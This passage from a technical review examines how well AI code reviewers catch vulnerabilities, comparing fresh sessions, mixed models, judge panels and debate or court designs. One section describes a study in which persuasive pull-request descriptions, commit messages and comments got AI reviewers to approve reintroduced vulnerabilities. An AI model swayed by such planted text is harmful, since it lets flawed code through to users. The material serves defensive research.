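| Opus 4.6, same session, second review | The conversation and its first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song compared the fresh Opus session that saw only the piece with each of the other nine arrangements. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the second review in the same session differed significantly from it.

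The scores are rough. The matching program could credit a finding for pointing to the right line even if it described the wrong problem. It also counted a correct report of an error that had not been planted as a false alarm, which made precision look worse than it was. Song did not check the matches by hand.

### A fresh session

A model that reviews its work in the same conversation still has the instructions and its own reasoning in its context, and it may justify them instead of examining the result. Song cites a 2026 study by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own answers but corrected the same errors when they seemed to come from someone else. A fresh session should help because it hides that the model wrote the work.

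Reviewing in a fresh session made little difference in Song's experiment. The F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the same session, a gap that chance could easily produce. Recall was slightly higher in the same session.

This corrects an earlier claim. In March, Song had reported in *Cross-Context Review* (2026) that the fresh session came first in all three runs of an experiment with the same pieces and the same Opus sessions. The paper's second version withdraws that statement, because the fresh session came first only in the first run:

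| Opus 4.6 arrangement | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, piece only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
| Fresh session with the request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

Song excluded the third same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody can confirm that they came from a model reviewing the work. Including that run would have made the fresh session's advantage over the same session significant. The other Opus records, which Song describes as unverified, are also of uncertain origin because the program that ran the sessions transcribed the results and kept no raw output.

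The experiment may also have been biased against the fresh session. In the first run, 20 of its 30 reviews were in English, while most of the others were in Korean. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings in English. The evidence for a fresh session is much weaker than the March version suggested, but because of this possible bias, the experiment doesn't show that a fresh session is useless. It is still easy to try, since it takes only one extra request.

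### Earlier verdicts in view

A second review in the same session had an F1 score of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a review in a fresh session. Precision fell from 26.2% for a single same-session review to 21.0% for the second. During the second review, the model could see the whole conversation as well as its first review, so the comparison with a fresh session doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier verdict.

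The wording of the request may explain part of the drop. The prompt included thanks, a suggestion that the model might have missed something, and a request to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned. A model that followed this request would leave its earlier correct findings out of its second list, and would lose credit for them if only that list was scored.

Song describes two earlier experiments with similar results. In the first, additional rounds of review increased false positives by 62% without raising recall. In a small pilot of the second, a worker, a verifier and a director examined the work in turn, and the verifier and director merely agreed with the conclusions they could see. Both experiments come from Song's own preprints, which have not passed peer review.

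The experiments on reported verdicts are better evidence about vulnerability detection. A "safe" verdict made Claude Sonnet 4.6 flag fewer vulnerable functions, and a "vulnerable" verdict made it flag more. A team that hides every earlier verdict would remove both effects, including the additional detections that "vulnerable" verdicts cause.

A reviewer can search for new flaws without seeing earlier verdicts, but must see a particular finding to confirm it. Products that search for flaws and then check them, including those that use the claim-by-claim checks described earlier, can therefore keep only the search stage fully independent. An independent search doesn't prevent the checking stage from wrongly rejecting a real flaw.

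### Withholding the author's explanations

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested two working AI review pipelines on real vulnerabilities. One ran Claude Code with each project's own review instructions, and the other used CodeRabbit. The researchers prepared 33 pull requests that reintroduced known vulnerabilities into copies of 20 open-source projects by undoing the security fixes. In the baseline test, each pull request's description and commit message listed only the changed files.

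Claude Code rejected 16 of the 17 pull requests it reviewed, and the one it accepted affected only a configuration that the project advises against. CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16 and accepted the other three because of a bug in its pipeline, which the researchers reported to the company. When they simulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three in each of five repeats.

Rejection rates of 94% and 81% are high for an AI reviewer, but the task was easier than most reviews. Every change undid a fix, often by removing a visible protection, and the project's history still contained that fix. The researchers counted a review as a rejection if it raised a critical concern and advised against merging, which is less strict than requiring it to name the vulnerability. All 33 pull requests were harmful, so the test could not measure the false positive rate.

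The researchers then tried removing the persuasive text from 32 of these pull requests, which the pipelines had approved with that text included. Emptying the description restored rejection in 16 cases. Also removing the commit message and code comments restored it in 12 of the other 16. The pipelines had approved the last four even in the baseline test, which used a plain description, so removing all the persuasive text restored detection in every case where the pipeline had caught the flaw at baseline.

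This is strong evidence of deference, because only the persuasive text was removed and the executable code stayed the same. When the researchers repeated the reviews with the text left in, Claude Code approved the code again in 76% of repeats and CodeRabbit in 66%. Some verdicts would therefore have changed even with the text left in, but chance can't explain a change in all 28.

Emptying the description was enough in 12 of 17 cases for Claude Code but only 4 of 15 for CodeRabbit, which seems to have been influenced more by the commit message and comments. Hiding only the description may therefore leave much of the problem in place.

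### What a reviewer loses without the description

The description tells a reviewer what the author meant to do. Suppose a pull request is titled "Let support staff read invoices", but the code also lets them delete invoices. A reviewer who sees the title can notice the mismatch, while one who doesn't may think the new permission is intentional. Withholding the description probably matters most for missing protections, which AI reviewers already find harder to detect than faults visible in the code.

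Alexopoulos and colleagues did not measure this loss. The closest evidence is Song's comparison of reviews with and without the original request. Withholding the request changed the F1 score by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song did not test these differences for significance. Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if its failed sessions count as reviews with no findings.

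So there is no sign that withholding the request did much harm. But each piece of code was short and self-contained, whereas a pull request changes part of a larger program, and its purpose may be much harder to guess. Information from outside the code also helped in the tests by Yu and colleagues, where the best prompt for DeepSeek-R1 included the commit message.

A team could avoid the choice by running one review without the explanations and another with them, and keeping the findings from both. The second review would catch contradictions between the description and the code, and persuasive text could not erase the first review's findings. This would double the cost and add false alarms. The early-verdict prompt in Liu and Gao's experiment was similar, but it gained only 5 points, perhaps because it let the model revise its first answer after seeing the notes.

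### A second model

Switching to another model did not reliably improve the results of a single review. GPT-5.4 had the highest scores in Song's experiment, but its lead over the fresh Opus session was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, inexpensive model, scored no higher than Opus.

The benefit appeared when Song combined two reviews. One fresh Opus session and one GPT-5.4 session, each shown only the piece, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%). Two fresh Opus sessions found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval about 7 to 22).

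The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the differences between the models. Song checked this by comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 sessions on the 29 pieces for which all the sessions had worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The three Opus runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, so any pair includes at least one weak run. The GPT-5.4 run in the mixed pair found 64. With other combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and the Opus pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%. The published comparison uses the best result for each and still favours the mixed pair, but a stronger second reviewer would produce the same pattern.

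Song looked for the effect in older data from a benchmark called ReaLMistake, where two models had checked their own answers for errors and a third, Claude 3 Opus, had checked the same answers. Mixed pairs caught only 0.5 percentage points more errors than same-model pairs, which was not significant. Where recall rose or fell, false positives moved in the same direction, as they would if the second model were merely more or less willing to flag errors. The models date from early 2024 and the task was to judge a whole answer, so this is weak evidence about current reviewers.

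An outside model also makes its own mistakes. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false positives from the GPT and Gemini sessions to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool associated with Claude as nonexistent.

### How often two reviewers both miss a flaw

If two reviewers' misses were unrelated, multiplying their miss rates would give the share of flaws that both miss. In practice, a flaw that one reviewer misses is often hard for the other as well. Write m₁ and m₂ for the two miss rates and r for the correlation between their misses. Then:

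both miss = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is how often the misses would coincide if they were unrelated. The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two yes-or-no outcomes. Multiplying it by r gives their covariance, which is how much more often the misses coincide than by chance.

Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of vulnerabilities. The first term is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and the square root is 0.24. With r = 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.24, or 12%, so 28% of vulnerabilities are missed by both reviewers.

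| Correlation between misses | Both reviewers miss | Extra flaws the second reviewer finds, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 24 |
| 0.31 | 23% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12 |
| 0.95 | 39% | 1 |

In Song's experiment, Opus missed 94 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed the same 65, or 43%. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 36% in common. Putting these figures into the formula gives r ≈ 0.31. Although the models came from different companies, together they found fewer errors than two reviewers with the same individual scores and unrelated misses would have.

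Correlation also limits the extra false alarms. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of safe changes, and the team sees every change that either one flags. The combined false positive rate is 19% if their false alarms are unrelated and 14.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

Teams can control some causes of correlated misses. Two different models may both miss a flaw because they accept the same false assurance in a description, and adding a model doesn't remove that shared cause unless the text is hidden. Applying a severity filter to both reviewers has a similar effect.

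Other causes lie in the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies.

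The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, so it is not a value of r. It does not apply to missed vulnerabilities, because two reviews that both fail to report a flaw always give the same wrong answer. The finding about accuracy is more relevant here. If it also holds for code review, a team that picks the two best models may get less variety than it would expect from models by different makers.

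### Panels of judges

Researchers have measured r more directly for panels of models that vote on a question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify the relationship between pairs of sentences, for example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

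effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges, so nine judges with r = 0.391 give 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of items, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

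The pattern is similar for code. Shu's *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) had seven models judge whether 3,241 solutions to short programming problems were correct. The correlation was lower, at about 0.28, so the seven judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for its best member. Even when the vote wasn't close, the panel accepted 39% of the incorrect programs. The programs had ordinary bugs, but accepting a faulty program is the same kind of error as missing a vulnerability.

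Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each problem's tests. A single vote can change a majority decision only if the margin is one vote, which was true of 16% of the programs. Letting the tests overrule the majority in those cases raised accuracy to 85.6%. The tests alone reached 87.6%, but they had an advantage because the full set they came from determined which programs counted as correct. A project's own tests may be much less useful for finding vulnerabilities, since a program can pass all of them and still be open to SQL injection.

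Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, compared with 0.40 among Gemini models. Adding five open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but more independent votes did not always make the majority more accurate.

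Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less in tasks of this kind. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that errors in repeated answers from the same Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one set of comparisons. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one answer to 48.2% with a majority vote of five.

Code reviews can vary more than judges' decisions because a reviewer can look in many places and report any number of problems, while a judge chooses between a few options. Two of Song's fresh Opus sessions on the same piece shared only 52% of the errors that either found. A second review may therefore help more than the results on judges suggest, though it will also bring more false alarms.

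How a team combines reviewers' answers matters as much as how many reviewers it has. Suppose three reviewers make errors independently, and each detects 60% of vulnerabilities and wrongly flags 10% of safe changes. If the team requires a majority, detection rises only to 65%, but false positives fall to 3%. If one flag is enough, detection rises to 94% and false positives rise to 27%. If the reviewers tended to make the same errors, either rule would change these rates less. Majority voting, which most studies of panels use, is therefore mainly a way to reduce false positives.

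### Models that review their own code

A coding agent may now write a change and then review it. On the ten pieces of code in Song's experiment, a fresh session of Opus, the model that wrote the code, had an F1 score of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 when given the request and 29.8% when not. On the tutorials, however, every outside reviewer did better than every Opus arrangement. Song suggests that the model that wrote the code may understand its structure better, but did not test the differences for significance.

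Opus scored higher on code because its precision was higher, meaning that a larger share of its findings matched planted errors. GPT-5.4 with the request found more of the planted errors in code, 40.0% compared with 36.7% for Opus, so a team that mainly wants to avoid misses would have little reason to prefer Opus.

Song's experiment also can't show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it naturally makes, because Opus planted the errors on request and could evidently describe them as errors. If a model accidentally creates a vulnerability by inserting a visitor's name into a query, wrongly treating the name as already checked by another module, it may make the same mistake when it reviews the query. Removing the earlier conversation by starting a fresh session would not correct that tendency.

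Kim and colleagues found evidence of this mechanism in a different task. When they used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grader scored too high, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the grader.

A fair test would collect vulnerabilities that several models introduced without being asked to, then have every model review all of the code in fresh sessions. A weak reviewer would miss flaws in every model's code, but a model with a blind spot specific to self-review would miss noticeably more in its own code than its general ability and the difficulty of the flaws could explain.

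Song ran one comparison on security, in which three models each audited two C libraries from three points of view. Audits by two models from the same point of view shared 15% of their combined findings on average, while audits by one model from two points of view shared 23%. Nobody checked whether the findings were real vulnerabilities, so the low overlap could mean the models found different flaws or raised different false alarms.

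### Replacing human review with several agents

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that human review should no longer be mandatory for most changes. AI agents would review routine changes, and people would handle high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which someone must be legally accountable. The work is a position paper and reports no new experiment. To reduce misses, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly based on different models, to agree before a change is accepted.

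If every agent must approve a change, one objection stops it. This rule is better for catching vulnerabilities, but flaws that all the agents miss still get through. When agents miss the same flaws, each added agent helps less than the one before. In Song's experiment, adding a third model raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Monperrus acknowledges that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots, and recommends specialised security models for the final approval. But specialisation doesn't guarantee a lower miss rate. In the test described earlier, the same model identified fewer vulnerabilities with OpenAI's Codex Security add-on than without it.

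The paper also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but Opus found between 29 and 56 of the same 150 errors in each of Song's three runs. An approval may therefore depend on the run, and anyone who can submit a change repeatedly has several chances to get it approved.

The case for removing people from review rests partly on the claim that they miss many deep faults, and the Chromium OS study shows that reviewers approved hundreds of vulnerable changes. But a human reviewer who is no better than the agents would still be useful if they caught some of the faults that all the agents miss. Monperrus would bring people in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold, so they would never see a vulnerability in a routine-looking change that every agent confidently approves.

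## Trials of adversarial review

Adversarial review tells a reviewer to attack either the code or another reviewer's findings, whereas independent review keeps the reviewer from seeing other people's claims about the code. The effect of adversarial review on misses depends on which target the reviewer is given. A reviewer told to attack the code looks for more flaws, which can raise the detection rate but usually produces more false alarms. A reviewer told to attack findings can only remove them, which reduces false alarms but causes a miss whenever a removed finding was a real vulnerability.

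In the first section's example, a reviewer caught 12 of 20 vulnerabilities and raised 98 false alarms. If a critic then rejects 70% of the false alarms and a sixth of the real findings, the developers receive 39 flags, 10 of them correct. Precision rises from 11% to 26%, but detection falls from 60% to 50%. A critic improves precision whenever it rejects a larger share of the false alarms than of the real findings, but it can't improve detection.

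Most systems combine both kinds of attack. *Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) presents VulTrial, a mock court. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonVul, in which three models debate their verdicts. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (Wang, 2026) adds a verifier that attacks the reports of three experts. The table compares each system with a single reviewer from the same study.

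| Trial | Reviewer | Detection | False positives | d' | Cost per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock court, 435 pairs | One GPT-4o reviewer | 19% | 17% | 0.10 | 1 model call |
| Same | Full court, all GPT-4o | 60% | 53% | 0.18 | 4 calls |
| Debate, 435 pairs | The most accurate of the three models, alone | 62% | 38% | 0.62 | 1 call |
| Same | All three, with debate | 80% | 40% | 1.08 | 3 to 9 calls |
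| Verifier, 262 functions | One expert | 100% | 82% | No finite value | $0.0006 |
| Same | Three experts | 100% | 92% | No finite value | $0.0021 |
| Same | Three experts and the verifier | 100% | 60% | No finite value | $0.0021, plus a local graphics card |

The first two trials used the PrimeVul pairs. Their d' values and some of their detection and false positive rates were calculated for this report from the published scores. Measured by d', the debate made the reviewers better at telling vulnerable code from patched code, while the court mostly made them flag more of both.

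### The mock court

VulTrial runs one model in four roles:

1. The security researcher reads the function and lists every potential vulnerability, with a reason and a likely impact.
2. The code author answers each allegation, either refuting it or accepting it and proposing a remedy. The prompt asks for a "respectful, authoritative, and confident" tone.
3. The moderator summarises both sides neutrally.
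4. The review board reads the code and everything the others wrote. It rules each allegation valid, partially valid or invalid, then assigns a severity and recommends an action.

One function in the test set didn't check for negative array indexes. The researcher alleged an out-of-bounds read and a problem with data types. The author accepted the first allegation and disputed the second. The board upheld the first allegation, rating it high severity, and partially upheld the second, rating it medium severity.

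VulTrial counts a function as vulnerable only if the board finds at least one valid, highly severe flaw that needs fixing immediately. Under this reporting threshold, a real flaw that the board rates as medium severity counts as a miss, even if all the agents agree that it exists.

With GPT-4o, the court judged 81 of the 435 pairs correctly and the single reviewer judged 40, an improvement that the conference abstract of *Let the Trial Begin* describes as "around double". But the single reviewer passed both versions in 74% of pairs, so it had few chances to get a pair right, and anything that made it flag more would have helped. When the two versions received different verdicts, the single reviewer flagged the vulnerable one 58% of the time and the court 62%. With GPT-3.5, the court raised the share of pairs judged correctly from 6% to 16%, but when the verdicts differed, the single reviewer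 flagged the vulnerable version 53% of the time and the court 52%, both close to chance.

The researcher's prompt probably explains part of this, since asking a model to look for violations makes it flag more code even without a court.

Widyasari and colleagues also tested the court with some roles removed: the moderator, the code author, both of these, or the moderator and the board. They report that the court performed best with every role present. More rounds of argument didn't improve the results with GPT-4o.

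Their most informative experiment changed how the roles behaved. They trained GPT-4o on examples from 50 pairs of functions to play one role, and left the other roles alone:

| Role trained | Detection | False positives | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 53% | 18.6% |
| Security researcher | 48% | 45% | 12.4% |
| Code author | 21% | 16% | 12.0% |
| Moderator | 57% | 47% | 22.1% |
| Review board | 47% | 41% | 16.6% |
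| All four | 21% | 20% | 10.3% |

Training the moderator produced the best result, possibly because its summaries became about 16% shorter. Training the code author had the largest effect on misses. Before training, the code author accepted two allegations for each one it refuted. Afterwards, it refuted four for each one it accepted, even though its training examples came from a model that had been told which functions were vulnerable and instructed not to deny real flaws.

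When the author defended the code more combatively, with the researcher and board unchanged, the court flagged 65% fewer of the vulnerable functions and 70% fewer of the patched ones. The author's refutations were almost as effective at clearing vulnerable code as safe code. The court's d', which measures how well it distinguished the two, stayed at about 0.19, so the more combative defence raised the threshold for flagging without improving the verdicts.

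### Three models and a debate

ReasonVul's three agents use different models and start from different material. The rule-checker runs on Phi-4 and receives the five most relevant rules from a secure-coding standard for C. The case-matcher runs on Llama 4 and receives the most similar known vulnerability from a collection of 6,956, along with its fix. The attacker runs on DeepSeek-V3, generates possible ways to break the function, and works back from them to a cause.

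If the three agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, each reads the others' reasons and either rebuts them or changes its verdict, for at most two rounds. If they still disagree, the function counts as safe. Peng and colleagues chose this rule to limit false alarms, and it raised the share of pairs judged correctly by about four percentage points compared with a vote after the debate.

One Linux kernel function had an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage. Only the attacker noticed the flaw. After it explained how an excessive input could cause the overflow, the other two changed their verdicts.

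The debate detected 347 of the 435 vulnerable functions. The attacker alone detected 270, with nearly the same false positive rate. In a second test of 879 pairs, ReasonVul also received the functions that call the code under review or are called by it. It detected 71% and wrongly flagged 44%.

The debate also discarded correct findings. Of the 88 vulnerabilities it missed, one of the agents had flagged at least 37 before the discussion began. If a single flag had been enough, the three agents would have caught at least 384 of the 435 vulnerabilities, or 88%. The false positive rate would have been at least 57%, because the case-matcher alone wrongly flagged that share of the patched functions. A team that has time to sort through the extra alarms might still prefer that rule.

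A newer model can do about as well without a debate. ReasonVul got 40% of pairs right. In Pinzger and colleagues' two-stage test on 200 pairs from the same collection, Claude Opus 5.5 got 42% right, with the advantage of access to the repository.

### Three experts and a verifier

Wang used 132 vulnerable and 130 patched functions from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of synthetic test programs. Three copies of DeepSeek-V3 reviewed each function, concentrating on its structure, known security patterns and unusual inputs. A small Qwen model then read the code and the three reports, looking for contradictions and claims that the code didn't support. Its verdict replaced the majority vote of the three DeepSeek-V3 copies.

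Adding experts without the verifier made the results worse. One expert wrongly flagged 106 of the patched functions and three experts wrongly flagged 119. The verifier cut this to 78 without rejecting any of the vulnerable functions.

False alarms clearly fell, but the test was too easy to show whether the verifier would wrongly dismiss a subtle vulnerability. Every arrangement detected every vulnerable function, as did the static analyser Cppcheck, which flagged all 262 functions. Wang acknowledges that real code would probably produce misses.

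The experiment also didn't include a single expert paired with the verifier. The two additional experts more than tripled the model fees and added false alarms, so one expert with a verifier might have done equally well for much less. Wang credits the three experts with naming the right type of flaw every time, but their answers were pooled, and a longer list is more likely to include the right type. The full arrangement took 68 seconds per function, compared with 14 for one expert.

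### A campaign to refute findings

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for faults in seven targets, including several security libraries. AI agents proposed about 171 candidate findings, and other agents tried to refute them. The search led to four CVEs and eight merged security-related fixes without a CVE. It cost about $250 in subscription fees, not counting Agarwal's own work.

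In the method's final form, one agent argues that a candidate is a real vulnerability while two others try to refute it. These opponents are given the claim but not the first agent's reasoning. Candidates that survive go through a second round with two advocates and three opponents, then a practical test, and finally review by a critic from a different model family.

The reviewers rejected about 79% of the candidates, most of them in the first round. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody checked how many of the roughly 135 rejected candidates were real. If one in twenty was real, the reviewers rejected about seven vulnerabilities, more than the number of CVEs the process produced.

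The campaign is best read as a case report, because one person ran it, chose the targets, sometimes overruled the agents and changed the method after each failure. Agarwal did not test the method with any of its parts removed, and points out that no agent found a vulnerability without human help.

Two of the failures are more instructive than the totals. In the first, the agents claimed that OpenSSL's code for encrypted messages contained a padding oracle. In this kind of flaw, a program responds differently to altered messages depending on whether the decrypted filler, or padding, looks valid. By sending many altered messages and comparing the responses, an attacker can gradually recover secret information. Ten agents assigned to check the claim, including a senior arbiter, all endorsed it. (Agarwal elsewhere counts all the agents in that campaign, more than 80.)

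A separate agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker could not have told them apart. The reviewers had all assumed that valid padding meant the program had recovered the real key. But even with valid padding, the program would have recovered a wrong key from an altered message, failed the next check and responded as it did to invalid padding.

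The other failure was a miss. The agents unanimously advised against reporting an integer overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library. They reasoned that an attacker would need a 174-megabyte file and had no plausible way to deliver one. Agarwal overruled them and had another agent search for a smaller trigger. It found one of 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw became CVE-2026-41254.

Agarwal proposes having a fresh agent argue for any finding that every reviewer has rejected, but hasn't tested this.

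### The court in use

VulTrial is also part of a working pipeline that monitors changes in more than 127,000 GitHub repositories. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several of VulTrial's creators, reports that by March 2026 the pipeline had found 203 vulnerabilities that the projects' developers confirmed and fixed. Of these, 118 had CVE numbers.

TitanCA first compares each function with known vulnerable code. If it finds no match, a trained filter checks the function and sends it to the court only if it looks vulnerable. The team originally ran the filter and the court side by side, but moved the court to the end because it needs several model calls per function.

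Because the filter runs first, the court can correct the filter's false alarms but never receives the functions that the filter clears. Zhang and colleagues state that debate catches what single models miss, but in their tests the filter kept just over 77% of vulnerable functions, so it would have discarded nearly 23% before any debate.

Zhang and colleagues accept this trade-off because they consider false alarms more damaging in practice, and they tune the system for a score that favours precision over detection. They don't report the court's own detection or false positive rate in use, or the pipeline's overall miss rate. The 203 confirmed vulnerabilities show that the pipeline is useful, but not how much the court contributes to that.

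### Assigned roles or extra computation

An adversarial system makes more model calls than a single reviewer, so some of its gain may come from the additional attempts. A fair test would compare it with as many independent reviews as it makes calls, but none of the three vulnerability benchmarks includes this comparison.

Much of VulTrial's gain in detection could come from making four model calls instead of one. The single GPT-4o reviewer detected 19% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 17% of patched ones. If four such reviews made unrelated errors and one flag was enough, together they would detect 57% and wrongly flag 52%. VulTrial's court, which also makes four calls, detected 60% and wrongly flagged 53%. Repeated reviews by one model tend to share errors, so four real ones would probably flag fewer functions than calculated. Still, the court's small advantage over the calculated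 result is weak evidence that its roles add much.

ReasonVul offers a closer comparison, between debate and a majority vote of the same three agents. Peng and colleagues report that the agents initially disagreed on 542 functions, and that debate settled 389 of these correctly, while a majority vote would have settled only 49. The figure of 49 conflicts with their other counts. Before the debate, the agents had made 846 correct flags on vulnerable functions. All three had flagged the same 133 functions, which accounts for 399 of those flags. The other 447 flags were spread over at most 302 functions, so at least 145 functions must have had two correct flags, and a majority vote would have settled those correctly.

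Based on each agent's accuracy, a majority vote would have settled about 330 of the 542. Its overall accuracy would have been about 63%, compared with 70% for the debate. On a separate validation set, Peng and colleagues measured 55% for the vote and 62.5% for the debate. The debate therefore seems to beat a vote by seven or eight percentage points, far less than the count of 49 implies.

Even this comparison gives an advantage to the debate, which makes up to nine model calls on a disputed function, while the vote makes three. Nobody has compared the debate with a vote of nine independent reviews. The agents also used different models and reference material, so their assigned ways of reasoning may not explain why they complemented each other.

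Researchers have compared debate with voting at equal effort on other tasks, and debate often loses its advantage. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that debate among copies of ChatGPT did significantly worse than a majority vote on the same number of answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, and that many gains and losses cancelled out.

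How a trial scores ties can decide whether debate beats voting. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), debate scored 11 points higher than voting on one set of open-ended questions when a question without a majority answer counted as wrong, but 2 points lower when the first answer broke the tie. Three yes-or-no verdicts always produce a majority, but written findings may not, because two reviewers may describe the same flaw in different words.

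*RedDebate* (2025), however, found that three turns of debate made models' replies safer than self-criticism did, even when the self-criticising model produced as much text. Debate may help more when participants have different information, as ReasonVul's do, than when copies of one model argue from the same information.

### How one participant can sway the rest

The kernel example shows debate at its best, with one correct agent persuading two mistaken ones, but debate can also lead agents to abandon a correct judgment when a mistaken agent argues against it.

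*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested debate between AI agents on mathematics and knowledge questions. One small model, Ministral-3-8B, solved 24.7% of a set of hard arithmetic problems in a single attempt, 48.3% when it revised its own answers in isolation, and 20.7% when it debated with copies of itself. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pitre and colleagues in which debating agents settled on a wrong answer under social pressure. Agarwal cites a study by Kraidia and colleagues in which a single persuasive agent could override a majority.

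More discussion doesn't reliably correct such errors. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that accuracy on a set of reasoning questions fell as the agents talked for more rounds before voting. ReasonVul's results also declined after two rounds, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the conversation getting longer.

In ReasonVul, one agent can clear vulnerable code without persuading the others. If two agents correctly report a flaw and the third keeps calling the code safe, the function counts as safe. The opposite rule for unresolved disputes would let one mistaken agent get safe code flagged as vulnerable.

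VulTrial gives the defence a further advantage by telling the code author to sound confident. Nobody has tested whether the tone affected the board, though it would be easy to compare a confident defence with a hesitant one that makes the same points.

### Running the code

Agents that argue from the same text can share a mistaken assumption. Repeating the argument doesn't expose it, but running the program can. In the OpenSSL case, every reviewer's reasoning depended on what the program did after finding valid padding, and the test showed that behaviour directly.

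The price-lookup function from the section on false assurances is a simpler example. Two reviewers might argue at length about whether it rejects negative numbers, but compiling it with a memory checker and calling `get_price(-1)` would show that it reads outside the array. To show that an attacker can exploit this, the test would also have to send -1 through the program's ordinary inputs, because another function might reject it first.

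A single working attack establishes a vulnerability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester picked the wrong input. The lcms2 reviewers judged the flaw by a trigger that was far too large, when a smaller one existed. The OpenSSL test was more conclusive because the claim predicted a specific difference between two responses, and there was none.

Tests can also be wrong. In Agarwal's work on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a test written to detect leaked information detected the result of its own calculation, and so appeared to confirm the flaw. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the target program's behaviour and not its own.

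A team that reports only the flaws it can reproduce will miss real ones that depend on rare timing or unusual hardware. Agarwal's method lets a well-argued finding proceed even if a test fails or can't be run, but marks it as unconfirmed.

### Whether the trials measured deference

None of these trials measured deference directly. The benchmark studies compared overall verdicts, but none gave the same reviewers the same findings with and without a false claim that the code was safe. A higher detection rate could equally mean that the reviewers resisted bad arguments better, searched more thoroughly, or flagged more code.

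The VulTrial experiment that trained the code-author agent comes closest to testing whether deference causes misses. When the trained agent disputed more allegations, the review board, which was not retrained, dropped most of its flags on vulnerable functions, so its verdicts clearly depended on the defence. But the training changed the content of the replies as well as their number, and some of the new refutations were correct. The published scores don't show how many real findings the board dropped because it believed a false reply.

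A direct test would keep the security researcher's list of findings the same and vary only the defence. For each vulnerable function, the board would see the list with no defence, with a defence containing only true statements, and with one that falsely claimed a check was present. If the board upheld a real finding in the first two cases and rejected it in the third, the false claim would have caused the miss. The same test on patched functions would show whether the board could still accept a correct defence.
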